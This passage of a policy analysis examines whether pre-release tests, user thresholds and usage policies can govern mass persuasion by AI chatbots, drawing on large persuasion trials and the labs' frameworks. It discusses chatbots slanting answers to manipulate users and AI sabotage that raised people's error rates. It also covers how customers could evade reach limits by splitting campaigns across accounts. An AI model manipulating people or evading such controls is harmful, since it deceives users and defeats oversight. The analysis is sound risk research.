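The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them as very large. These companies must assess how their services could harm elections, public debate, public health and users' well-being, then reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

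Basing the DSA's threshold on user numbers makes sense if the harm from persuasion depends heavily on reach. The DSA can cover a popular chatbot without anyone testing how persuasive it is, and it also applies to the large social networks where influence operations look for an audience. But a threshold based on user numbers can miss small services that are dangerous, such as a fraudster's chatbot that does a great deal of damage with only a few thousand victims.

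ChatGPT has enough users to qualify for the DSA's strictest duties. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2025, more than twice the threshold. But those duties apply to platforms, which publish what their users post, and to search engines, which help people find pages. ChatGPT does some searching and also writes its own answers. Designating only the search feature could leave out the private conversations that worry people most.

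In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT and had not designated it. Any later designation remains unconfirmed.

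## Whether tests before release can measure harm that depends on scale

The EU's Code of Practice expects companies to set measurable tiers for manipulation. A company can measure how persuasive a model is in an experiment, but nobody can observe before release how many people it will reach. Once persistence is included, the formula for a campaign's effect is:

people changed = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

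The effect per person is the change in the proportion of people who hold a view after hearing from the model. A pre-deployment evaluation can measure it by comparing volunteers who talk to the model with volunteers who don't. If the testers survey the same people a month later, they also learn how much of the effect remains. They learn nothing about how many people the model would reach after release, because they recruited the audience themselves.

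Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A voter has to receive a political message before deciding whether to accept it, and they argue that almost all earlier research on AI persuasion had studied only acceptance.

Suppose model A is expensive to run and reaches only 100,000 people, but changes the opinions of 4 per cent of them, or 4,000 people. Model B comes free with a popular messaging app and changes the opinions of only 1 per cent of its 50 million users, or 500,000 people. A developer with a threshold of 3 per cent would hold back model A and release model B, which changes 125 times as many people's opinions. Measuring persistence would not help if the two effects faded at the same rate. If 40 per cent of each effect lasted, model A would have changed the opinions of 1,600 people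 and model B those of 200,000.

### The number of volunteers a test needs

The developer could lower the threshold to 1 point, but small effects are hard to detect. Suppose the outcome is a yes/no answer on which people are about evenly split, such as whether they support a policy. The testers accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there (5 per cent significance) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). The number of people they need in each group is then

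n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.9 / δ²

where δ is the effect as a fraction, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. To detect an effect of 3 points, the testers need about 4,400 people in each group. To detect 1 point they need about 39,000, because an effect a third the size takes nine times as many people. On the same assumptions, a test with 610 people, the size of Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points if it split them evenly between two groups.

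These numbers are for detecting whether there is any effect. Determining which side of a threshold a model falls on can be harder. Model A is 1 point over the 3-point threshold, so testers would again need about 39,000 people per group to be confident that it had crossed it.

Testers can use smaller samples if they also ask people for their views before the conversation. Most of the variation in people's views afterwards comes from their earlier views, and testers can subtract that part. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by 64 per cent, to about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 3 points and 14,000 to detect an effect of 1 point.

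A large AI company could afford these tests. Chen and colleagues estimated that a conversation with a participant recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, cost about $2.39, including the cost of running the model. At that price, even the largest test above, with 78,000 people in two groups, would cost less than $200,000. Finding enough participants would be harder. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so one such test would use up most of them, and many people in the next model's test would already have taken part in a persuasion experiment.

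### What the large trials found

Academic researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute have run trials large enough to measure fairly small effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

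A shift of 10 points on this scale could occur without anyone switching sides, for example if everyone moved from 60 to 70. The formula uses the proportion of people who switch, so a developer that set a threshold on the 0–100 scale would have to convert points into that proportion.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did ask people how they would vote. Their models argued for one of the two main candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* gives the size of the American trial, and Scientific American gives the sizes of the other two. The table shows how much more likely people were to choose a candidate if the model had argued for that candidate instead of the opponent.

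| Election | Participants | Difference in vote choice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These differences combine two effects, since one group heard arguments for the candidate while the other heard arguments against. The smaller change within a single group is more useful for the formula. For example, support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points among Canadians whose model argued for him.

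The results vary so much between elections that a single figure for a model's effect per person makes little sense. With a threshold of 5 points, a developer would have had to act after testing in Canada or Poland, but not after testing only on American voters. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the models and instructions used in the trials, and part to Americans having had years to form an opinion of Donald Trump. A developer cannot test every electorate and every issue before each release.

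Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared more recent models with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they showed one group a short advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Another group discussed the policy with one of four models. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the models by an average of 20.3. In a second trial of 6,157 people that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect across two issues (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

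Even a trial of this size could not clearly separate models of similar ability. On the minimum wage, one of the two issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5, but the margin of error on each estimate was about 2.7 points. A developer would need many more volunteers to tell whether its new model was slightly more persuasive than its last one.

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between models and advertisements. The newer models may be more persuasive, as Chen, Kalla and Le conclude, but the instructions also changed. In that study, the researchers told the models to build rapport, listen actively and use simple language, and the models typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In August 2025, the newer models were given simpler instructions or asked to use facts, and they typically wrote 614 words. Some of the apparent progress may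 therefore come from the instructions.

### Model size, post-training and prompting

A threshold that applies when a developer releases a new model works best if persuasive power comes from new models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it does by varying one factor at a time: model size, post-training (the additional training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant), and prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation).

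| Change | Added persuasion, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the main training run | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies, added to open models | 2.3 |
| The same addition to commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
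| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o date from August 2024 and March 2025. Post-training made a bigger difference to their persuasiveness than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer that tested only models with a new name, or only those that used much more computing power, would have missed this difference. The threshold therefore has to apply to updates too. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if their abilities have grown enough, but it can't know whether a version has become more persuasive without testing its persuasiveness.

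Prompts are harder to test for, because customers write them after release. A developer can include several prompts in its test, but the best one for one model may work poorly for another. When Chen, Kalla and Le used the same fact-based prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with that prompt, because it had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier and larger trial, would have measured about half the model's persuasive effect.

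Customers can also build software around a model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would change a person's mind. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used the trained GPT-4o to choose one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

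In the University of Oxford's announcement, Hackenburg describes this as evidence that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The result is less worrying than that suggests, because GPT-4o, a large proprietary model, was choosing the replies. Training the small and large open models on successful conversations produced no significant gain. OpenAI could in principle have closed the account of a propagandist who used GPT-4o in this way. However, someone could probably train an open model to choose the replies, and a test of Llama 3.1 8B before its release would not have covered either arrangement.

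Counting the factual claims a model makes might give developers a quick substitute for trials with volunteers, because software can do it in minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between their test conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had received their post-training from a commercial developer. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that a model's use of sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people changed their minds. The model's suggestions for practical action, such as calling a state representative, had a much stronger association with persuasion. A developer that screened its models by counting claims could therefore miss a persuasive model that argued in a different way.

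The evidence is also mixed on whether a model is more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This matters for the formula because a written message can reach far more people than a conversation, so a propagandist might do better with written messages even if they are slightly less persuasive.

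### How long the effect lasts

In the two trials that followed people for about a month after they talked with GPT-4o or other chatbots about candidates and policies, a substantial part of the persuasive effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American trial by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of their paper.

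Even the share of a persuasive effect that lasts depends on how testers measure it. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 trial, support for lower college fees rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, so about 38 per cent of the effect lasted. For the same conversations, 57 per cent lasted when the researchers averaged three questions on a five-point scale. About a third of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

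A month is also a long time to hold back a finished model. A developer could release the model first and do the follow-up survey later, but the survey would then not be a pre-release test. Or the developer could assume that about 40 per cent of the effect will last, as with earlier models. That seems reasonable for similar models, since persistence varies much less than reach.

How much persistence matters depends on the harm. A campaign that contacts voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only until the polls close, while one that turns people against a vaccine needs it to last until their next appointment. A model that talks to the same person every day can renew the effect before it fades. The trials measured only one or two conversations, but Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow to trust and feel attached to them. A four-week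 test before release can't detect any increase that takes six months to develop.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary users

Trials probably make a model look more persuasive than it would be among the public, because volunteers have agreed to talk to it, are paid, and have nothing else competing for their attention. In the trials by Lin and colleagues, participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to real politics. But that knowledge might also have put participants on their guard and made the measured effect smaller.

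Chen and colleagues tried to measure how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks offering $1 for a conversation with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, or fewer than 1 in 100. If 5 per cent of those 73 changed their minds permanently, the campaign would have persuaded about four people.

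The researchers then estimated that changing one vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that advertisements would be only 1 per cent as effective in real life as in the experiment, and that chatbots would be fully as effective. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote. If chatbots were also only 14 per cent as effective in real life, their cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on a figure for which the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

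Some evidence suggests that people need little encouragement to keep talking with a model. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants the same fee whether they exchanged two messages with the model or ten, and conversations averaged seven messages. But these participants had already opened a survey, and the researchers doubt that the public would voluntarily hold long political discussions with a model.

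Campaigns might find cheaper ways to start conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that political campaigns already send billions of text messages, and a model could answer everyone who replies. Manipulation inside a chatbot that people already use would also largely avoid the problem of finding an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. If somebody slanted the answers of a chatbot with 100 million users and changed the minds of just 0.1 per cent of those users, that would be 100,000 people. A test would need almost 4 million people per group to detect an effect that small.

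### Tests for biological and cyber risks are proxies too

Defenders of a persuasion threshold can reply that no test before release measures the final harm. OpenAI's biology tests do not measure how many people will try to build a weapon, whether they can get the materials, or how many people would die. If leaving out part of the causal chain made a test useless, OpenAI would have to give up its biology threshold too.

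This reply answers the general complaint that persuasion experiments are artificial, but not the narrower objection that they don't measure how many people a model will reach. In biology, one success can be enough for severe harm, so a large increase in what a model can do is dangerous even if very few people misuse it. In mass persuasion, reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If model A is four times as persuasive as model B, but model B reaches 500 times as many people, model B could do more harm.

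Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Their damage can also depend on volume, but an attacker can increase the volume by running more copies of the model. A propagandist can run more copies too, but still has to get the attention of people who can stop reading. A developer can therefore learn more about the likely scale of harm from testing how well a model attacks computers than from testing how well it argues.

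The objection doesn't apply when the target is one important person, such as an official who holds a state secret, because reach then hardly matters and the effect per person is the right thing to measure. Volunteers in a trial would still be a poor substitute for a trained official, but biology tests have the same kind of weakness.

### What a test can rule out

A test can also show that a model lacks an extreme ability. A developer would not need thousands of volunteers to rule out the near-universal persuasiveness of OpenAI's old critical level. If a model failed to persuade any of 100 people to do something mildly against their interests, such as giving up a small bonus, its true success rate in that situation would almost certainly be below about 3 per cent. Testing against a threshold of 30 percentage points takes only about 44 people per group.

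High thresholds therefore take few resources to test, while low ones take many and would hardly be worth testing for current models. On Chen, Kalla and Le's measure, every model they tried moved average opinion by more than 10 points, so even Grok 4, the least persuasive, would have exceeded a 3-point threshold.

The developer also has to be sure that it has tested the model at its most persuasive. GPT-5's results show how easily testers could choose the wrong prompt, and a later update or software added by a customer could make the model more persuasive than it was when tested. A developer can partly address these problems by trying many prompts, repeating the test after each major update, and setting the threshold well below the level it fears. The result would still apply only to the kinds of people and decisions in the test. As King writes of Google DeepMind's experiments, success in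 one domain does not predict success in another.

A test can miss a persuasive effect that is small but would still change many minds across a mass audience. If a test with 4,400 people in each group finds no effect, the true effect could still be as high as about 2 percentage points. At that rate, a model that reached 50 million people could change up to a million minds, so the developer would have no grounds for calling the risk small. A null result is therefore reassuring about a model's use in private conversations with a few targets, but not in a service with tens of millions of users.

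### Staged release and limits on reach

If a test leaves out reach, a developer can control reach instead of trying to predict it. OpenAI has cited the low usage limits on deep research as a reason to be less concerned about mass persuasion. A developer could make this a rule by first releasing a model to a limited number of people, then raising the limit as evidence comes in. Anthropic once promised to consider staged release for models with advanced hacking skills, and the EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties according to how many users a service has.

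The developer can use the formula to set the limit. Suppose it decides that a new model must not cause more than 10,000 lasting changes of mind during its first stage. Tests suggest an effect of up to 15 points, and earlier studies suggest that 40 per cent of it will last. The developer can then let the model hold persuasive conversations with about 167,000 people, since 167,000 × 0.15 × 0.4 is about 10,000. If the first stage shows that the effect on ordinary users is only 2 points, the developer can raise the limit to 1.25 million.

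The developer could measure the effect on ordinary users by inviting people to join a study, giving a randomly chosen half of them early access, and surveying both halves over several months. A popular service could recruit 39,000 people per group much more easily than a survey website could, and the study would capture repeated conversations in people's normal lives. But users would have to consent, since a company that secretly experimented on its customers' political opinions would be doing much of what the threshold is meant to prevent. Those who consented might differ from other users.

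A limit on the number of users would work better if it applied to each customer who connects a model to their own service. Limiting the total number of users would make little sense, because most people use a chatbot to write emails or fix code. A customer could, for example, run a chatbot that discusses public policy with up to 10,000 people a month, but would have to tell the developer what it was for and who was paying for it before reaching more. The developer would then review the few customers who could do the most damage, instead of deciding whether every persuasive sentence was legitimate.

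Such a limit works much better for conversations than for published text. The developer can count the conversations a scammer's chatbot has with 50,000 pensioners, but it sees only one request when a consultancy asks for an article and then pays to show it to five million people. Customers could also split a campaign among several accounts, and only an investigation would uncover this. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't limit how many people the model reaches or withdraw the model if later stages look bad.

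Google DeepMind could apply the same arithmetic without changing its threshold. Anyone who decides whether a model has met the company's critical capability level (CCL) must already assume something about how many people the model will reach. If the company published that assumption, it could compare it with actual use after release and reopen the assessment when the model reached more people than expected. It would still have to act on what it learned from monitoring, because a test before release cannot detect when a model's reach exceeds what the company assumed.

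## Whether slow and spread-out harm counts as severe

Even if a developer could predict exactly how many minds a model would change, it would still have to decide whether the damage justified a capability threshold. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic losses as severe, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Google DeepMind also counts slower harm as severe, and treats the slowness only as a reason not to require more expensive protection against model theft.

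Google DeepMind does not specify how much harm is severe. The glossary it added to its framework in April 2026 defines safety cases, alert thresholds and several kinds of assessment, but not severe harm. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its experts could therefore decide either way on whether a stolen election is severe harm without violating the framework. OpenAI's staff have less freedom because its definition of severe harm includes a number of deaths, and a stolen election does not directly cause any.

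OpenAI's definition leaves room for some diffuse harm. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not require a single incident, so thousands of separate deaths could count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. It also notes that some people have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, although investigations continue. If a chatbot drove one in 100,000 of those users to serious self-harm, 7,000 people would suffer grave harm in separate incidents. That rate is invented, but the example shows that small effects on many people can meet OpenAI's definition if the effects are physical or financial.

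### Four pathways to severe harm

Under OpenAI's definition, a stolen national election would count as severe harm only if the new government then started a war or wrecked the economy, and by then it would be hard to isolate the model's contribution. So far, there is little evidence that AI has changed who won an election. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. The article also describes a New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting and reached up to 20,000 voters.

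Incitement to mass violence could easily meet the definition. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide in which hundreds of thousands of people died. RTLM did this without AI, so a government that used a chatbot for the same purpose might not be doing anything net new. AI that let a small group incite violence without a radio station would be a stronger case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that political actors may use AI to spread extremist views, but its chapter on manipulation links no deaths to such use. Persuasion trials don't settle whether AI could incite mass violence either, because changing someone's opinion of a policy is very different from getting them to kill. They would also miss a campaign that recruited a hundred killers from an audience of ten million.

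Fraud has the opposite problem, since many cases are well documented but the losses would have to total $200 billion. If each victim lost $5,000, criminals would have to defraud 40 million people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says criminals already use AI-generated content to get money and sensitive information out of people, but its chapter on manipulation doesn't estimate victims' losses. OpenAI hasn't specified whether money that passes from a victim to a thief counts as economic damage. Fraud on this scale is possible in principle, especially if AI agents can run scams without staff, but banks and governments would have many chances to respond before losses grew that large.

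Manipulating a few powerful people requires much less reach. A model that convinced a president that a missile attack had begun could cause a war within the hour, which would meet both the severity and the timing criteria. There is very little evidence for this pathway. The closest experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* involved 108 people who worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents and had $30 at stake. AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. This is worrying for officials who let an AI assistant do their reading, but a president also has advisers, intelligence agencies and other sources that could contradict the model.

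Mass violence and manipulated leaders therefore best fit OpenAI's severity test, though they have the least evidence behind them. Election interference, which OpenAI emphasised in 2023, is the only one of the four harms that would fail the test even if it succeeded completely.

### What the sceptics found

Some researchers doubt that AI has made mass persuasion much more dangerous. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier drew on existing research in communication, cognitive science and political science to argue that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown.

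On quality, they argued that polished content can conflict with a propagandist's other goals, such as looking authentic, since a shaky phone video may be more believable than a perfect one. On personalisation, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their argument that generative AI does little to improve the systems that deliver tailored messages to particular people, and that most of those people don't pay attention to the messages anyway. The three also thought it unproven that AI would make content more persuasive.

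That last point is now out of date for conversations, because the large trials of 2025 showed that chatbots can change political opinions. The argument about personalisation has held up better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies find that personalising a message adds about 3 percentage points to its effect, while others find little or no difference.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the outsized effects many people had predicted. Their reasons included that mass persuasion is difficult by any method and that people who already have far too much to read and watch are hard to reach. They considered politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms much more important than AI.

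The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is currently widespread, or that it works better than what people write. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

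This is good evidence against the prediction that AI would swamp the 2024 elections, but it cannot exclude small effects. In an election with 5 million voters and a margin of 20,000, a campaign could change the winner by getting just over 10,000 people, or about 0.2 per cent of voters, to switch sides. An ordinary opinion poll could not detect such a change, let alone attribute it to a chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, says more generally that when people add AI to an already complex process and the results change, it can be hard to trace the change back to the AI.

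Campaigns have also changed since 2024, when much of the fear concerned deepfakes and targeted advertisements. Reports cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describe AI models exchanging text messages with voters on behalf of political campaigns and covert influence operations. A review of 2024 is little help in judging how well that works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk could rise sharply as people come to depend on AI, or level off because persuasion is harder outside the laboratory.

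### AI against expert persuaders

OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares a risk with what people could already do in 2021. Skilled human persuaders were available then, so comparing AI with them is a useful test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

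The first three experiments measured how much a text conversation changed people's agreement with a British policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers offered the best in each expert group up to £1,000. One group was selected through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

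| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but showed no statistically clear improvement in persuasiveness.

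The models' advantage came from how much they could write. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models only tied with the coached champion debaters. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted ones.

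The largest gap was in fundraising. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. This is relevant to fraud because it shows that a model can persuade strangers to give away real money. But the sum was tiny and the charity was real, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could persuade people to hand over their savings.

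### Cheaper persuasion and better persuasion

These results show how much one conversation changes a person's mind. The net new criterion also covers cost, which could matter more. At the experiments' median length of 14 minutes, a million conversations would take about 233,000 hours. Wages would come to £7 million at the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, and finishing within a month would require nearly 1,500 full-time debaters.

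A government or a rich political party could have paid 1,500 debaters to run such a campaign in 2021. Using AI would save it money and make each conversation somewhat more persuasive, but the kind of outcome would be much the same. A single activist could never have hired that many debaters. If that activist can now run the same campaign with a chatbot, the outcome is net new under OpenAI's wording, even if the chatbot is no more persuasive than the debaters would have been.

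However, the activist would still have to find a million people willing to argue about politics for 14 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. If a campaign spends 10 per cent of its budget on writing and the rest on distribution, eliminating the writing cost lets it reach only 11 per cent more people.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically compatible with no effect. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to do much lasting damage to a country's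 politics. The researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

There is therefore a good case that persuasion is net new for small groups, but the case is weaker for governments and for the manipulation of leaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and the experiments did not test it against people the participants already trusted. A minister's long-standing adviser may be much harder to out-persuade than a debating champion.

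### Harm that builds up without a single event

The sceptics mostly ask whether AI persuasion has had a large effect by itself. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms can also lead to a catastrophe by making society less able to withstand other shocks. She divides existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive, into two kinds. A decisive risk involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources. An accumulative risk involves smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

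Her main example is a scenario set in 2040, in which personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

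Manipulation can make a disaster worse without causing it. Suppose a cyberattack causes a blackout that would kill 1,000 people if the public trusted official instructions and 5,000 if it didn't. If manipulation had destroyed that trust, it would account for 4,000 deaths, but an investigator would probably attribute them all to the cyberattack. A framework that assesses each capability separately could miss this contribution.

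Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic showed that shocks can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the real world is complex, and calls for simulations and monitoring that could give early warning. This is a sensible research plan, but it doesn't yet provide an estimate of how much manipulation weakens a society.

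OpenAI and Google DeepMind already accept a similar argument about AI research. A model that speeds up research may not hurt anyone directly. OpenAI tracks the ability to do so partly because rapid progress could create new risks faster than its oversight can handle them, and Google DeepMind describes it as a risk factor that could reduce society's ability to manage AI. If the companies accept an indirect path to severe harm for AI research, they need a further reason to reject one for manipulation. They could reply that one company can speed up research and measure the effect by itself, whereas a loss of public trust has many causes outside AI.

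That reply affects which remedy would work. If twenty companies' models each add a little to public distrust, every company can truthfully claim that its next release will make almost no difference, and a threshold for individual models could let them all through. Kasirzadeh instead recommends a network of oversight bodies that would each watch a sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Someone could therefore agree with her about the harm and still oppose a capability threshold for persuasion.

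### A finding or a choice of values

Whether a manipulated election would lead to thousands of deaths is an empirical question, but deciding whether it would be severe harm even if nobody died requires a value judgment. No experiment could show that losing a fair election matters less than losing $200 billion. OpenAI's wording reflects this, since the footnote that defines severe harm contains the phrase "choosing to set a high bar".

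Reasonable arguments support the choice. People can count deaths and dollars without agreeing about politics, whereas an AI company that judged damage to democracy might have to decide which election results were legitimate. The company would have a stake in the answer, especially if a candidate wanted to regulate it. A wider definition could also let in many other serious harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and leave less attention for pandemic risk.

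A company could define the harm by how a campaign works. For example, it could count a covert operation as severe if it used false identities to hold conversations with a tenth of a country's voters. The company would then not have to decide who should have won the election or prove that the operation changed the outcome. One tenth would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is any threshold for deaths. The concern about attention is a reason to add few categories, but it does not by itself show that democratic harm should be the one left out.

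OpenAI can defend a definition of severe harm limited to deaths, injuries and financial losses, but it should present that definition as a decision about what matters most. It says only that persuasion does not fit its criteria, which makes the exclusion sound like a finding about persuasion. For elections, the exclusion follows mainly from how OpenAI chose to define severe harm.

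## What usage policy enforcement catches and what it misses

OpenAI can close an account without defining severe harm, because its usage policy applies to campaigns of any size. How well the policy protects people therefore depends on what its rules cover and how many breaches the company finds.

### What OpenAI's rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, prohibit customers from using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The ban covers fraud, spam, impersonation and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization presumably means discouraging people from voting.

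OpenAI does not seem to have tightened these rules to make up for the threshold it removed in April 2025. It already restricted campaigning and lobbying at that time. In October 2025 it adopted a single policy for all its products, and its *Usage policies* of November 2025 had the same wording on manipulation and campaigning. The latest revision mainly concerns training other models on OpenAI's output, protecting children, high-stakes uses and national security.

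OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning, which OpenAI bans, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to everyone, including people who don't work for a campaign.

| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or script for a person to deliver | Producing campaign emails, texts, posts or comments at scale |
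| Brainstorming slogans | Adapting messages to individual voters or groups, even if a person checks them before sending |
| Summarising polls for internal use | Working out which voter should get which message |
| Planning events and writing staff memos | Running a public chatbot that talks to voters |

OpenAI also prohibits fake voter letters and fake comments, so the consultancy with two hundred invented residents would break several rules. But an honest campaign that sends truthful, signed emails to its supporters would break the rules too. OpenAI says it restricts campaigns to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is a reason to limit scale even when nobody is deceived.

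The Model Spec is less specific. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from the February 2025 version against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views". In the 27 October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI pledges more broadly not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Human agency became one of the document's five main values a year later.

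### How investigators find a campaign

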